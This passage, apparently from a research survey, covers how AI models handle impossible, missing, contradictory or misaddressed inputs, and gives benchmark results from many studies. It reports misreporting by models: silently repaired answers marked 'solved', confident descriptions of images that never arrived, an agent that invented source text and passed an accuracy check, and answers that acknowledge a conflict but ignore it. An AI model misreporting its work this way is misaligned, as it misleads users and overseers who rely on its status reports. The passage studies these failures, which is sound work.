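| Claude Sonnet 5 | Took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down | Those for a beam touching the bed along its whole length | Solved |
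| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Used the reading without checking it | Numbers based on the reading | Solved |

Fable 5.1 repaired the flaw and disclosed the repair. Sonnet 5 nearly found the flaw when it wrote that a raised end would not show downward movement, but then drew the wrong conclusion. A program that read only the status would treat these two replies and Haiku 4.5's as equally good.

### How often the models rejected impossible problems

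Three models rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Haiku 4.5 rejected two. The table shows eight of the 14 models. The first column of results comes from a separate set of 25 sound problems.

| Model | Separate problems solved (of 25) | Impossible versions rejected (of 30) | Sound versions rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
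| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Models that solved more problems generally rejected more of the impossible ones, with large exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, whereas Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7.

The ten rejections by gpt-oss-120b are not evidence that it noticed any flaws. It also rejected 14 sound problems, and the only reason it gave each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models made 279 rejections, and 275 of those named the actual flaw.

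Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 received 90 impossible problems in total and recognized the flaw in all of them, but reported it in the status for only 78. In the other 12 replies, they stated the flaw without rejecting the problem. In 11 of these, they answered a corrected problem. In the twelfth, Opus 5 combined the forces at collapse with a load the beam could never carry, and its answer described no possible state of the beam.

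Eight of those 12 replies concerned the gauge, which is easy to set aside, so models may repair other kinds of flaw less often. The same three models also stated the flaw in 11 of their 23 misses on a set of simpler problems. AI raters judged whether a reply stated the flaw, without a human expert, but Yang and Wang checked the repairs by comparing the numbers with the answer keys.

Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of its 23 misses, but in five of those eight it still gave numbers for the impossible state. This is worse than repairing the problem and saying so, because the answer doesn't follow from any corrected version of it. In *CausalT5k* (2026), a test of reasoning about cause and effect, five models spotted 77% to 91% of the planted traps, but in about half of all cases they named the flaw and then gave a final answer that ignored it. For example, a model might mention that another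 factor could explain a result and then endorse the causal claim.

### Offering the label "flawed"

Yang and Wang retested four Claude models with a status field that offered "flawed" instead of "cannot solve". A model that chose "flawed" had to name the type of defect and explain it. The prompt still didn't tell the models to check for flaws. The researchers ran both formats over the same period. Each cell of the table shows the number for the old format, then the number for the new one.

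| Model | Pairs | Impossible versions rejected | Sound versions solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Rejection rose sharply in three models. Sonnet 5.5 had little room to improve, and its gain could be due to chance. Six of Sonnet 5's 16 attempts at impossible problems in the old format ended without a reply, so its starting score of zero partly reflects unfinished attempts.

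Three of the models solved fewer sound problems with the new label, and false alarms account for little of the drop. Sonnet 5.5 rejected none of the sound problems in the new format but still failed to solve five of them. Yang and Wang don't establish the cause. A developer who tested only impossible problems would have seen three large gains and one small one, and missed the drop on sound problems.

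The label may have made models check more as well as report more. Opus 4.8 did not mention the flaw in most of its earlier misses, yet it rejected every impossible problem once the "flawed" label was available. An instruction to check the problem first had a similar effect in a smaller test of five models on nine pairs. The models rejected 43 of 45 impossible problems with either the instruction or the label, compared with 18 in earlier runs with neither.

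Results also varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in the retest with the same prompt. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its results normally vary that much.

### Whether disclosed repair is a failure

Fable 5.1's reply about the gauge counts as a miss in this study, but it might satisfy an engineer. It pointed out the contradiction and gave correct answers for the beam and loads described, which she could use immediately if someone had misread the gauge. After GPT-6-Astra's rejection, she would have had to correct the problem and resubmit it. Li and colleagues would presumably give Fable 5.1 full marks, since they accept an answer that is correct under stated assumptions.

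The case for rejection is that the model couldn't know which item was wrong. When a site measurement contradicts a calculation, the engineer may have reason to doubt the calculation. For example, one of the loads might be further left than the problem states, which would push the left end down. Fable 5.1's answers would then be wrong for the actual beam, and anyone who saw the status "solved" would have no reason to check them.

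Some repairs are also riskier than others. Twice, when asked about a beam under a load that would make it collapse, Opus 5 instead calculated the answer for the heaviest load the beam could carry. It explained that it had done so, but the beam would still collapse under the load the user specified. Fable 5.1 made a safer repair when a problem described a loose disk as tight. It gave the pressure between the disk and shaft as zero, which is correct for a loose disk and would probably prompt an engineer to recheck the problem.

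A program that reads only the status would fare worse than the engineer. It would miss all 11 repairs, because every repaired answer had the status "solved". The model mentioned six of the repairs in the data block's "reason" field and the other five only in the surrounding prose. A programmer would have had little cause to check the "reason" field when the status was "solved", because the instructions required a reason only with "cannot solve".

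Disclosing a flaw can also fail to protect human readers. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, found that the most common failure was to acknowledge conflicting evidence and then give a dangerous recommendation. A reader who sees the model acknowledge the conflict may assume that the model has resolved it.

Repairing a flawed problem and disclosing the repair is therefore a good reply when the person who will act on the answer sees the correction and the answer is consistent with it. Even then, "solved" is the wrong status, because the model solved a different problem from the one it received. In this study, a model that chose "cannot solve" was supposed to leave every answer blank, so it could not submit a repaired answer and a warning together.

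### A separate field for doubts

Requiring one status for a whole set of answers can lose correct ones, even when the model is right to reject the input. In a follow-up, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Yang and Wang asked 12 models for four quantities about each beam. Three of the quantities don't depend on the stated load, so they still have correct answers when that load is more than the beam can carry. On one such beam, Opus 5.5 worked out all three in its prose. It then explained that the format allowed only one status, reported "cannot solve" and left the answers blank, so a program reading only the answer fields would have missed the three correct answers.

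Yang and Wang tried giving each answer its own status. Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 impossible beams under the ordinary wording, which asked for "cannot solve" if the model "cannot give a valid answer". It rejected 10 when they reworded the rule to cover any quantity without a valid value, and 14 when each answer had its own status. In all 14, it declined only the impossible quantity and got the other three right.

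Separate statuses can preserve good answers, but they don't reliably make a model report a flaw. The improvement from using them did not carry over to new designs, where Opus 5 rejected 20 of 40 with separate statuses and 19 with one. The researchers had also suspected that models accept impossible problems to avoid giving up their valid answers. If so, Opus 5 should have rejected fewer beams when it had more valid answers to lose. Instead, using a single status, it rejected 14 of 20 when the impossible quantity was the only one requested and 18 of 20 when there were three others.

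"Cannot solve" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the problem is too hard for the model or that the problem has no solution. For gpt-oss-120b, it meant that the problem was too hard. A program should treat the two cases differently, perhaps by passing a hard problem to a stronger model and returning an impossible one to the sender. A confidence score would not separate them well. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a model's ordinary confidence in its answer helps show whether the answer is right, but not whether the question has an answer.

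A developer could instead add a field for doubts about the input, which the model can fill in whether or not it gives an answer. For the beam with the contradictory gauge, the output might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answers | Left end rises 3.49 mm, and so on |
| Calculation completed | Yes |
| Doubt about the input | Contradictory data |
| Details | The gauge shows the left end 2.84 mm down; the answers leave this reading out |

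The third entry comes from a fixed list, so a program can act on it, for instance by holding the results until an engineer has seen them. The details are for the engineer. This format keeps the useful part of Fable 5.1's reply and would let the program detect the repair. It would still need testing on sound problems, given what happened with the label "flawed".

Models don't always use such a field. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the replies' text, and asked how people were reacting. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of its prose answers, and all 40 times when a form required it to choose a sentiment. When the form also allowed "insufficient evidence", GPT-5.5 never invented one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented a reaction 90% of the time with that option, compared with 98% in prose. Nine open-weight models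 did so between 60% and 100% of the time with the option.

Fixed lists led to more invented answers than free text. Usman also gave the models records of support calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer in all 20 cases, because the form required one from a list. In the text field for a quotation, it never invented one and wrote that no quote was available. A required list should therefore include a "not known" option.

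An honest model may break the required format if it has no field for doubts. When asked to fill in the form about the post, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a prose explanation every time, which a program expecting data would treat as a crash. For the untranscribed calls, Claude Opus 4.8 returned a small data block of its own that gave the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman recommends training models to do this, since the program's operator can at least find out what went wrong.

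How the software enforces a format matters too. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent, running on a Qwen model, that was supposed to look up values in datasheets. The software forced the model to start filling in the answer form with its first word, so it could not open the document. It still supplied the right values, along with invented source text, and passed the accuracy check. The developers found the fault only by reading the record of its actions. A field for reporting doubts would be of little use to a model that could not read the input.

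### Asking about the input separately

A developer can also ask about the input in a separate request. In the follow-up study, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when asked for full answers with a single status. In ten of those 21 replies, it wrote that the load or speed was above the limit. When Yang and Wang asked only whether the beam could carry the load without collapsing, or the disk could reach the speed without bursting, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and accepted all 40 sound ones.

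Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the difference. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most two of 20 impossible beams in the main test, including beams loaded 10% or 30% past collapse. When asked separately for the collapse load, the models were typically off by no more than 0.014%. Giving Opus 5 a tool for running calculations made no clear difference. In 22 of the 28 impossible problems it accepted with the tool, its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

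*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in older models. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 11% of faulty science questions when told to answer them, and 95% when asked whether they had an issue. But all the test questions were faulty, so this result, unlike Opus 5's, doesn't rule out that the model flags questions whether or not they are faulty.

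Ahn and colleagues also read 646 replies in which GPT-4 had answered a question that it identified as faulty when asked. In about 35% of them, it did the arithmetic without considering whether the result made sense. In one question, Jake takes 561 clubs from a pile of cards that has only 543, then returns 111. GPT-4 answered that 93 were left. In about another 25% of the replies, it answered only the part of the question that could be answered.

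The newest models may not need a separate question for problems like these. In the follow-up, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, including some only 0.01% over the limit, and rejected none of 70 sound ones. But without a warning, the same two models missed more than half of the flawed database questions in Lin and colleagues' test.

Opus 5 also had the advantage of a question that specified exactly what to check, which a developer can't always write. An engineering firm knows that beams collapse and disks burst, so it can write a question for each. For a separate check on the head of personnel's message about the salary file, a developer would have to write a much vaguer question, such as whether she meant what she wrote, and the model would have no limit to calculate.

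## Documents that are missing, cut off or contradictory

If an assistant asks the head of personnel whether she meant "do share the salary file", she can answer at once because she wrote the message. But a secretary who asks for a summary of a report someone else wrote may be asking because she has no time to read it. If the report gives two different figures for last year's sales, she probably can't say which is right.

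She also can't see what the model received. The file may look complete on her screen when only half of it, or none of it, reached the model. She would soon notice if the assistant misread her instruction, but she hasn't read the report, so five invented points about it would look to her like a real summary.

### Files that never arrived

To test how models handle missing inputs, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the older o3 model gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI attributes such answers to training, where a reasoning model can earn rewards by overstating what it has done.

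Later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later with GPT-5.2, gives the share of replies that the company classed as deceptive. In the missing-chart test, OpenAI counted any attempt at an answer as deceptive, so the figures may not be comparable with GPT-5's 9%.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chart missing, strict rules for the output | 34.3% | 88.8% |
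| Chart missing, lenient rules for the output | 34.1% | 54% |
| Web browsing tool returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Conversations from ordinary use | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI found that some prompts had strict requirements such as "Only output an integer", and that GPT-5.2 followed the format instead of reporting that the chart was missing. Usman's forms had a similar effect. But the format explains only part of the change, because GPT-5.2 also did much worse than GPT-5.1 when the rules were lenient. Anyone who looked only at the overall rate would have missed this problem, because GPT-5.2 improved in ordinary conversations.

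GPT-5.2 was much more honest about a broken browsing tool than about a missing chart, possibly because the tool returned an error message and a missing chart produces none. The questions also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, upload software usually has a count of the files that arrived, and it could easily pass that count to the model, even when it is zero.

*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of images. The researchers sent models 200 questions about pictures, in 20 categories that included X-rays, number plates and paintings, without attaching any pictures. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the nonexistent pictures without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added an instruction that developers often use in testing such models, to base statements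 on "the visual evidence in the data", most of the models described the nonexistent pictures without expressing doubt 90% to 100% of the time.

The models invented specific details about images they had not been given. GPT-5 described kidney tissue when asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with textbook features. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each. It often reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease more often overall. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, so a patient whose photograph failed to upload could get a frightening diagnosis.

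The same models noticed a missing picture more often in the companies' ordinary chat products than through the developer API. That advantage disappeared when the prompt included "Number of attachments: 1". A failed upload could create the same conditions if the software counts the files a user selected rather than the files that arrived.

Correct answers are poor evidence that a model received the picture. On six standard tests of image understanding, Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy with the images removed. A model can often work out the answer from the wording of the question and general knowledge. A developer who rewards correct answers may therefore be training models to answer without looking. To check whether a model uses an image it has been given, *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares its answers to the same question with and without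 the image. If removing the image makes no difference, the model may not have used it.

Text can go missing in the same way. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. A placeholder stays unfilled when a program sends its template without inserting the document, so the model receives something like "Summarise [REPORT TEXT]". OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, in conversations about health, GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when information might be missing, although it scored slightly higher on the points that doctors agreed a good reply should cover.

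Sometimes an assistant has to act on the fact that a document is missing. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on realistic workflows, includes a case with a missing itemised receipt. Under the policy the agents had to apply, the missing receipt triggered a special exception as well as the rule on lodging. Of 64 runs that got the main rulings right, 21 never cited the exception.

An agent can also report a document missing when it isn't. In another task from *Harness-Bench*, an agent had to collect participants' documents from their attachments and remind only those who had not sent everything. An agent running on software called Hermes skipped one attachment, so it wrongly recorded that participant's declaration as missing and sent them a reminder. Before telling someone that a file is missing, an assistant should check that it has opened everything it received.

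### When the words and the picture disagree

Material that is present may still be wrong. In *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models that accept both text and images, all of them now old. They used GPT-4o to add one of seven kinds of error to the text of mathematics questions with pictures, producing 300 questions of each kind, and people checked the altered questions. The models answered each question twice, once without further instruction and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. The table shows average detection rates across the ten models.

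| Error | Example or description | No instruction | Told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear reference | "One group of balls is removed", when there are two groups | 7% | 40% |
| Grammar or wording | A car "travels for 60 m and 2 hours" | 5% | 38% |
| Misused term | A square with a "radius" of 10 cm | 6% | 42% |
| Irrelevant or incorrect condition | Extra information with no bearing on the answer | 3% | 33% |
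| Missing condition | A necessary number left out | 6% | 38% |
| Conflicting conditions | Two values for the same quantity | 4% | 23% |
| Misguided logic | A wrong formula offered as guidance | 25% | 62% |

The models detected bad reasoning far more often than bad data. Even after the instruction, they detected fewer than a quarter of the questions with conflicting conditions. In Lin and colleagues' database test, newer models detected nearly all the contradictory questions once warned. That test used single questions without pictures, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from an easier task.

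Yang and colleagues also recorded whether a model relied on the text or the image when the two conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the image in 63% of cases and the text in 36%. Grok 3 followed the image in 41% and the text in 56%, and Cohere's smallest model followed the text in 70%. All ten models followed one or the other at least 95% of the time. Without the instruction to check, none pointed out the error in more than about 16% of these questions, so they usually relied on one source without telling the user about the conflict.

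When a user's words contradict an attached file, an assistant shouldn't assume by default that either is correct. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of eight rings and asks a question about "the four rings". She may have miscounted, but she may also have attached the wrong photograph, in which case her words are the better guide. If the assistant mentions that it sees eight rings, she can work out which mistake she made.

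All the questions in this test contained errors, so the results give no false alarm rate.

### Text lost or damaged in conversion

Assistants often receive text that another program has extracted from a file, and that program can leave out part of the file. Some extraction programs read only the body of a Word document and drop the headers, footers and footnotes. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a manual with a pressure limit outside the main text. The user sees the limit on the page, but the model never receives it, so its summary omits it.

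If the program that extracts a document's text skips the footnotes, even a careful model can't detect the omission, because the text it receives has no visible gap. The extraction program would have to report that it skipped them. This can happen by accident, although the researchers discuss it as something an attacker could exploit.

Other damage leaves signs. A file that breaks off may end in the middle of a sentence, carry the label "page 3 of 12", or refer to a schedule that isn't there. An assistant can check for these signs before it answers, but the check is less useful if another program has already tidied the text. *MinerU-Popo* (2026), a system for cleaning up converted documents, uses a model to find sentences that a page break, column or table has cut in two so they can be rejoined. Most users would want this silent repair, but if the system joins the wrong halves, the assistant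 may receive a fluent sentence that was not in the original document.

Bad scans can also put spaces in the wrong places. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) imitates similar damage by inserting spaces into words, so that a contract begins "This Promoti on A greemen t". It reports that models do not get steadily worse at finding information as the damage increases. A developer who tests only clean and very badly broken text could therefore miss the level of damage that causes the most trouble.

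A garbled word shows that something went wrong, but if a scanner turns "30 days" into "80 days", the sentence still makes sense. The assistant can find the error only if the correct figure appears somewhere else, and then the error looks like a contradiction.

### A contract with two notice periods

Suppose the owner of a small firm rents a photocopier. A summary clause at the front of the contract gives a notice period of 30 days, and a schedule at the back gives 60. She asks an assistant how much notice she must give to end the contract. The table shows what happens if she acts on each possible reply.

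| Reply | If 30 days is correct | If 60 days is correct |
|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | Her notice is valid | Her notice is 30 days short |
| "60 days" | She may pay for 30 days she didn't need | Her notice is valid |
| "45 days" | She may pay for 15 days she didn't need | Her notice is 15 days short |
| Quotes both periods and where they appear | She can look into it, or give 60 days to be safe | The same |

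If the assistant silently chose 30 days, it might cost her another month's rent, or a whole year's if the contract renews automatically. If she looked at the summary clause, she would find the same figure and have no reason to check further.

Averaging is reasonable for two measurements of the same thing, such as two weighings of a parcel. But a notice period is a term the parties agreed on, and nobody agreed on 45 days. The owner couldn't trace the figure because it appears nowhere in the contract.

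If clause 2 of a contract gives a notice period of 30 days but Schedule B gives 60, the assistant should first look for a clause that says which part takes precedence, as many contracts have one. If the schedule takes precedence, the assistant can answer "60 days" and briefly mention the other figure. If no clause settles it, the assistant can quote both figures in one or two sentences: "Clause 2 gives 30 days, but Schedule B gives 60. Giving 60 days' notice would satisfy both."

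Asking the owner whether the contract means 30 or 60 days would be less useful, because that is what she asked the assistant to find out. She may have to ask the rental company or a lawyer, and she can do that only if she knows about the conflict.

The safer notice period to assume also depends on who is giving notice. If the owner wants to know how soon the rental company could take the photocopier away, she should plan for 30 days. An assistant that always chose the longer period would lead her to count on time she might not have.

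*ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that looks for conflicts among retrieved documents before it answers. It then bases its answer on the most credible source, lists the conflicts and the sources, and states how confident it is. Its developers point out that the usual scores for such systems ignore how they handle conflicts. They propose a score in which a correct answer counts for 35%, detecting the conflict counts for 25%, and the rest depends on how well the system resolves the conflict and how faithfully it uses its sources.

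A developer can also ask the model to mention conflicts. *ConflictScore* (2026) uses two prompts for writing a report from several documents. Both include an instruction to be concise, but only one adds instructions to hedge and acknowledge conflicts. A third prompt, for multiple-choice questions, allows only the letter A or B, so the model cannot report that the documents conflict.

Quoting both figures doesn't help if the assistant then recommends 30 days' notice, which would be the failure described in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*.

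### Inconsistencies that don't matter

Documents often contain harmless inconsistencies. A report may call the same company "Hartney Ltd" and "Hartney Limited", or have percentages that add up to 101 because of rounding. If the assistant flagged them all, a user who asked for a summary would get a list of corrections instead, and might overlook an important one.

How common these faults are depends on what counts as one. *Agent-R²* (2026) describes a manual check of 100 computer-assembled office tasks. The attachments were consistent with each other in 95 of them, and one of the other five mixed data on graphics chips with data on Bitcoin mining machines. The check covered only names, dates and assumptions across files, so it would have missed many small faults within a single file. A contract that several people have revised over the years probably contains more of these.

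An assistant can deal with most of these faults by checking whether they change the answer to the user's question. For a contradiction, it can work out the answer under each version and compare them, for example when the photocopier owner asks whether she can still end the contract by 31 December.

| Days left until 31 December | Answer with 30 days' notice | Answer with 60 days' notice | Does the conflict matter? |
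|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 45 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 20 | No | No | No |

With 75 days left, the assistant can say yes, though it would be sensible to add that she should give notice within 15 days. With 45 days left, it has to tell her about the conflict. If she had asked for the monthly rent, it wouldn't need to mention the notice period.

By this test, the low score for irrelevant conditions in Yang and colleagues' study looks less worrying. A model that ignored the extra information may have done what the user wanted when that information had no effect on the answer. Training models to flag every such case could make them worse assistants.

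The test is harder to apply to a broad request. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract before signing it presumably wants to know how to end it, so the conflicting notice periods belong in the summary. Someone who asks only for a spelling check hasn't asked about notice, but she would probably be glad to hear about the conflict. The assistant can decide cases like this by the stakes, since mentioning the notice periods could save her a month's rent, unlike mentioning that the contract uses both "Ltd" and "Limited".

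When text is missing, the test is whether the missing part could change the answer. If the photocopier contract broke off before the schedule, the assistant would see a single notice period of 30 days and no contradiction. It should give that figure but add that the file ends before Schedule B, which may contain different terms. If the owner asked whether the contract allowed her to move the photocopier to another office, the assistant couldn't safely answer no just because the text it had didn't mention moving it.

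## Messages meant for someone else or damaged on the way

The photocopier contract was faulty before anyone uploaded it. A message can also be sound when sent but reach the wrong reader or lose part of its content on the way. Lawyers and pilots have long dealt with such messages, and both professions have rules for the recipient.

### Rules for lawyers and pilots

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that US states can adopt for their lawyers. Under the ABA's *Rule 4.4*, a lawyer who receives a document about a client's case, and knows or reasonably should know that someone sent it by accident, must promptly tell the sender. The Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Third Persons* has the same wording. Its comments give a misaddressed email as an example and explain that the notice lets the sender "take protective measures".

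The rule protects the sender and anyone whose secrets are in the document. It requires little of the recipient, who doesn't have to work out what the message was for or who should have received it. It also covers a lawyer who overlooked an obvious mistake, since that lawyer "reasonably should know" that the document was sent by mistake.

Some places require more. According to *4.4:300 Receipt of Inadvertently Transmitted Documents*, Arizona's lawyers must also leave things as they are for a reasonable time so that the sender can act. The State Bar of California requires lawyers to read no more than they need to determine that a document is privileged, or legally confidential. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 4.4* is the strictest of these. If a lawyer learns of the mistake before looking at a document, the rule forbids looking at it and requires the lawyer to follow the sender's instructions about returning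 or destroying it. But it allows a lawyer who reads the document in good faith before learning of the mistake to keep and use it.

Pilots guard mainly against mishearing. A controller may tell a pilot to climb to 5,000 feet, and the pilot may hear 9,000. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore advises pilots to read altitudes, headings and runway assignments back to the controller so that both can check them. The FAA's *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* also tells pilots to include their aircraft's identification, which shows the controller that the right aircraft received the instruction. This matters more when two aircraft with similar call signs share a frequency, because a pilot could correctly hear an instruction meant for the other aircraft and act on it.

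The FAA's training handout *VFR Pattern ATC Readbacks* advises pilots to read back the critical numbers, acknowledge the rest and ask about anything unclear. An assistant could similarly repeat the payee and the amount before it makes a payment, but ignore a typo like "reprot".

Reading an instruction back catches mistakes only if the other person listens. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* points out that the FAA only advises pilots to read instructions back, but requires controllers to check that the readback is correct. An assistant can similarly note how it understood a request, but the user isn't required to read the note.

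Either rule would help the programmer who typed her lunch order into the wrong window. Under the lawyers' rule, the assistant would tell her that the message seems meant for someone else. Under the pilots' rule, it would say it is the coding assistant and is about to write an ordering module, and she would see the mistake herself.

### Working out whom a speaker is addressing

Voice assistants have mostly avoided this problem by making users say a wake word, such as the assistant's name, before a request. Researchers have also tried to detect the addressee directly. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) cites studies from 2006 and 2011 that used gaze or other nonverbal signals. It also describes a 2025 test on recordings of three-person conversations, in which GPT-4o identified the addressee 80.9% of the time, compared with 80.6% for always giving the most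 common answer. GPT-4o's score fell to 75.2% when the testers added estimates of where people were looking.

Those estimates came from video and may have been wrong. Al-Ratrout and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a room, which gave them the exact direction each person faced. They wrote 40 conversations of 30 turns, each between two invented people with an AI agent present. At every turn, a model playing the agent had to decide whether to respond or stay silent.

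In 880 of the 1,200 turns, the wording made the addressee clear. Qwen3.6 correctly decided whether to answer on 99.5% of these and Mistral Small 3.2 on 98.6%. Nemotron 3 answered every turn meant for it, but also answered 61.9% of the turns meant for the other person. For example, it often responded when Tom said, "Fair enough, Robin, let's lock down those milestones." All three models are small enough to run on a single graphics card, so these results may not apply to the leading models.

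The other 320 turns, such as "What are the most critical success factors for this project?", could have been meant for either listener. The researchers had decided in advance whom the speaker meant. The speaker faced the intended listener in 200 of these turns and the other listener in 120. The table shows how often the models decided correctly before and after the researchers told them which way the speaker faced.

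| Model | Speaker faces the intended listener | Speaker faces the other listener |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 56.0% → 99.5% | 55.0% → 9.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 70.0% → 96.5% | 62.5% → 11.7% |

The scores in the last column make the models look worse than they are. People who read similar turns without knowing which way the speaker faced did no better than chance, so the direction was the best clue available. The models followed it, but it was wrong on those 120 turns.

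Warning Qwen3.6 that the direction was sometimes misleading didn't help overall. With the warning, the model got more of the 120 conflicting turns right but more of the other 200 wrong, so its total stayed at 210 out of 320. A stronger warning, to rely on the conversation when the clues disagreed, lowered the total to 205.

A chat window gives the assistant a similar clue, because a message typed there looks as if it is meant for the assistant. But the wording of the lunch order suggests that it was meant for someone else. Al-Ratrout and colleagues didn't test cases where the two clues conflict. Whenever their wording made the addressee clear, the speaker also faced that listener. The scores of about 99% therefore don't show that a model would recognize a remark meant for Robin if Tom was looking at the agent when he made it.

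An agent can also be too reluctant to speak. *When2Speak* (2026) reports that four models trained to take part in group conversations spoke less than 1% of the time when they should have stayed silent, but missed 74% to 79% of the turns on which they should have spoken. Silence is often right in a group, where the intended listener has probably heard the remark. But the programmer's colleagues never received the lunch order, so if the assistant says nothing, she may not learn of the mistake until lunch fails to arrive.

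### Misplaced text in ordinary chat

No published study appears to test how chat assistants handle messages meant for someone else. Nobody seems to have measured how often such messages arrive, so the rate of one in 1,000 used for the lunch order is a guess.

The closest test concerns the opposite mistake, in which a remark meant for the assistant reaches another reader. Suppose a user pastes an email, asks the assistant to improve it, and types "I barely slept last night" underneath. The model usually receives both as one block of text, so it may treat the remark as part of the email. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on 300 requests of this kind, made from code, prose and technical posts, with and without the remark.

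Every model sometimes put the remark into the edited text, from 7.7% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B to 66.7% for OLMo 2 32B. The table shows the study's three leading models.

| Model | Casual remark on the next line | Markers around the pasted text | Markers and an instruction to leave out other text | Remark that fits the pasted text, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19% | 2% | 0% | 56% |
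| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | 12% | 0% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 3% | 0% | 64% |

The user may not notice the error, because the result can read smoothly. In one technical question, DeepSeek V4 Pro turned the remark about sleep into "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified", which the user could easily have posted in public.

Putting a blank line before the remark didn't reliably help any model, and it made three of them worse. Putting markers around the pasted text helped 19 of the 20 models. Chat software can often tell which text a user pasted, so it could add the markers itself. Claude Code's chat box in the VS Code editor already does this for longer pastes, but 100 of the 300 test texts would have been too short for it to mark.

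The last column suggests that, without markers, models rely partly on subject matter. They were more likely to include a remark that resembled the text above it, such as a code comment typed below some code. If the same is true of whole messages, the lunch order is one of the easier cases to recognize as misaddressed, and a note to a colleague about a bug in the same project would be much harder.

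Dictation software can alter a message before it reaches the assistant. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) describes tools that use a language model to tidy up what the user said. If such a tool transcribes "don't send it" as "do send it" and then polishes the sentence, the assistant receives fluent text with no sign of the error. According to the paper, no known study had measured the harm from this rewriting as of August 2026.

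### Messages between agents

Developers increasingly divide a job among AI agents, which send one another requests and results that people often don't read. A mistake in one of these messages can therefore pass through several agents before anyone catches it.

In some early systems, agents did not always recognize messages meant for them. In *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024), several copies of GPT-4 reviewed a scientific paper together. One copy led the group, and its messages went to all the others. When it addressed a message to another copy by name, that copy sometimes failed to recognize that the message was for it, and the software had to remind it that its name was in the message.

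Signing a message helps the recipient tell the sender's instructions from its own. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) gave two copies of a small model different priorities for choosing a delivery service, such as speed and reliability. When one copy sent the other a signed message, the recipient never mistook the sender's priority for its own. When the message was unsigned, Qwen3-4B made that mistake in 14.6% of its answers, but Llama 3.1 8B never did. When the recipient read the other copy's stored internal state, laid over its own, instead of receiving text, both models made the mistake about half the time.

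In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues deliberately dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages between agents working in teams. They ran the teams more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repairs and office work. Their main analysis covers 15,882 runs with a fault, of which 80.2% failed.

A failure counted as silent if the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble and failed later. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, and the rate depended heavily on what had happened to the message.

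| What happened to the message | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of it was missing | 76.2% |
| Its content changed | 26.3% |
| An old message arrived in its place | 10.0% |
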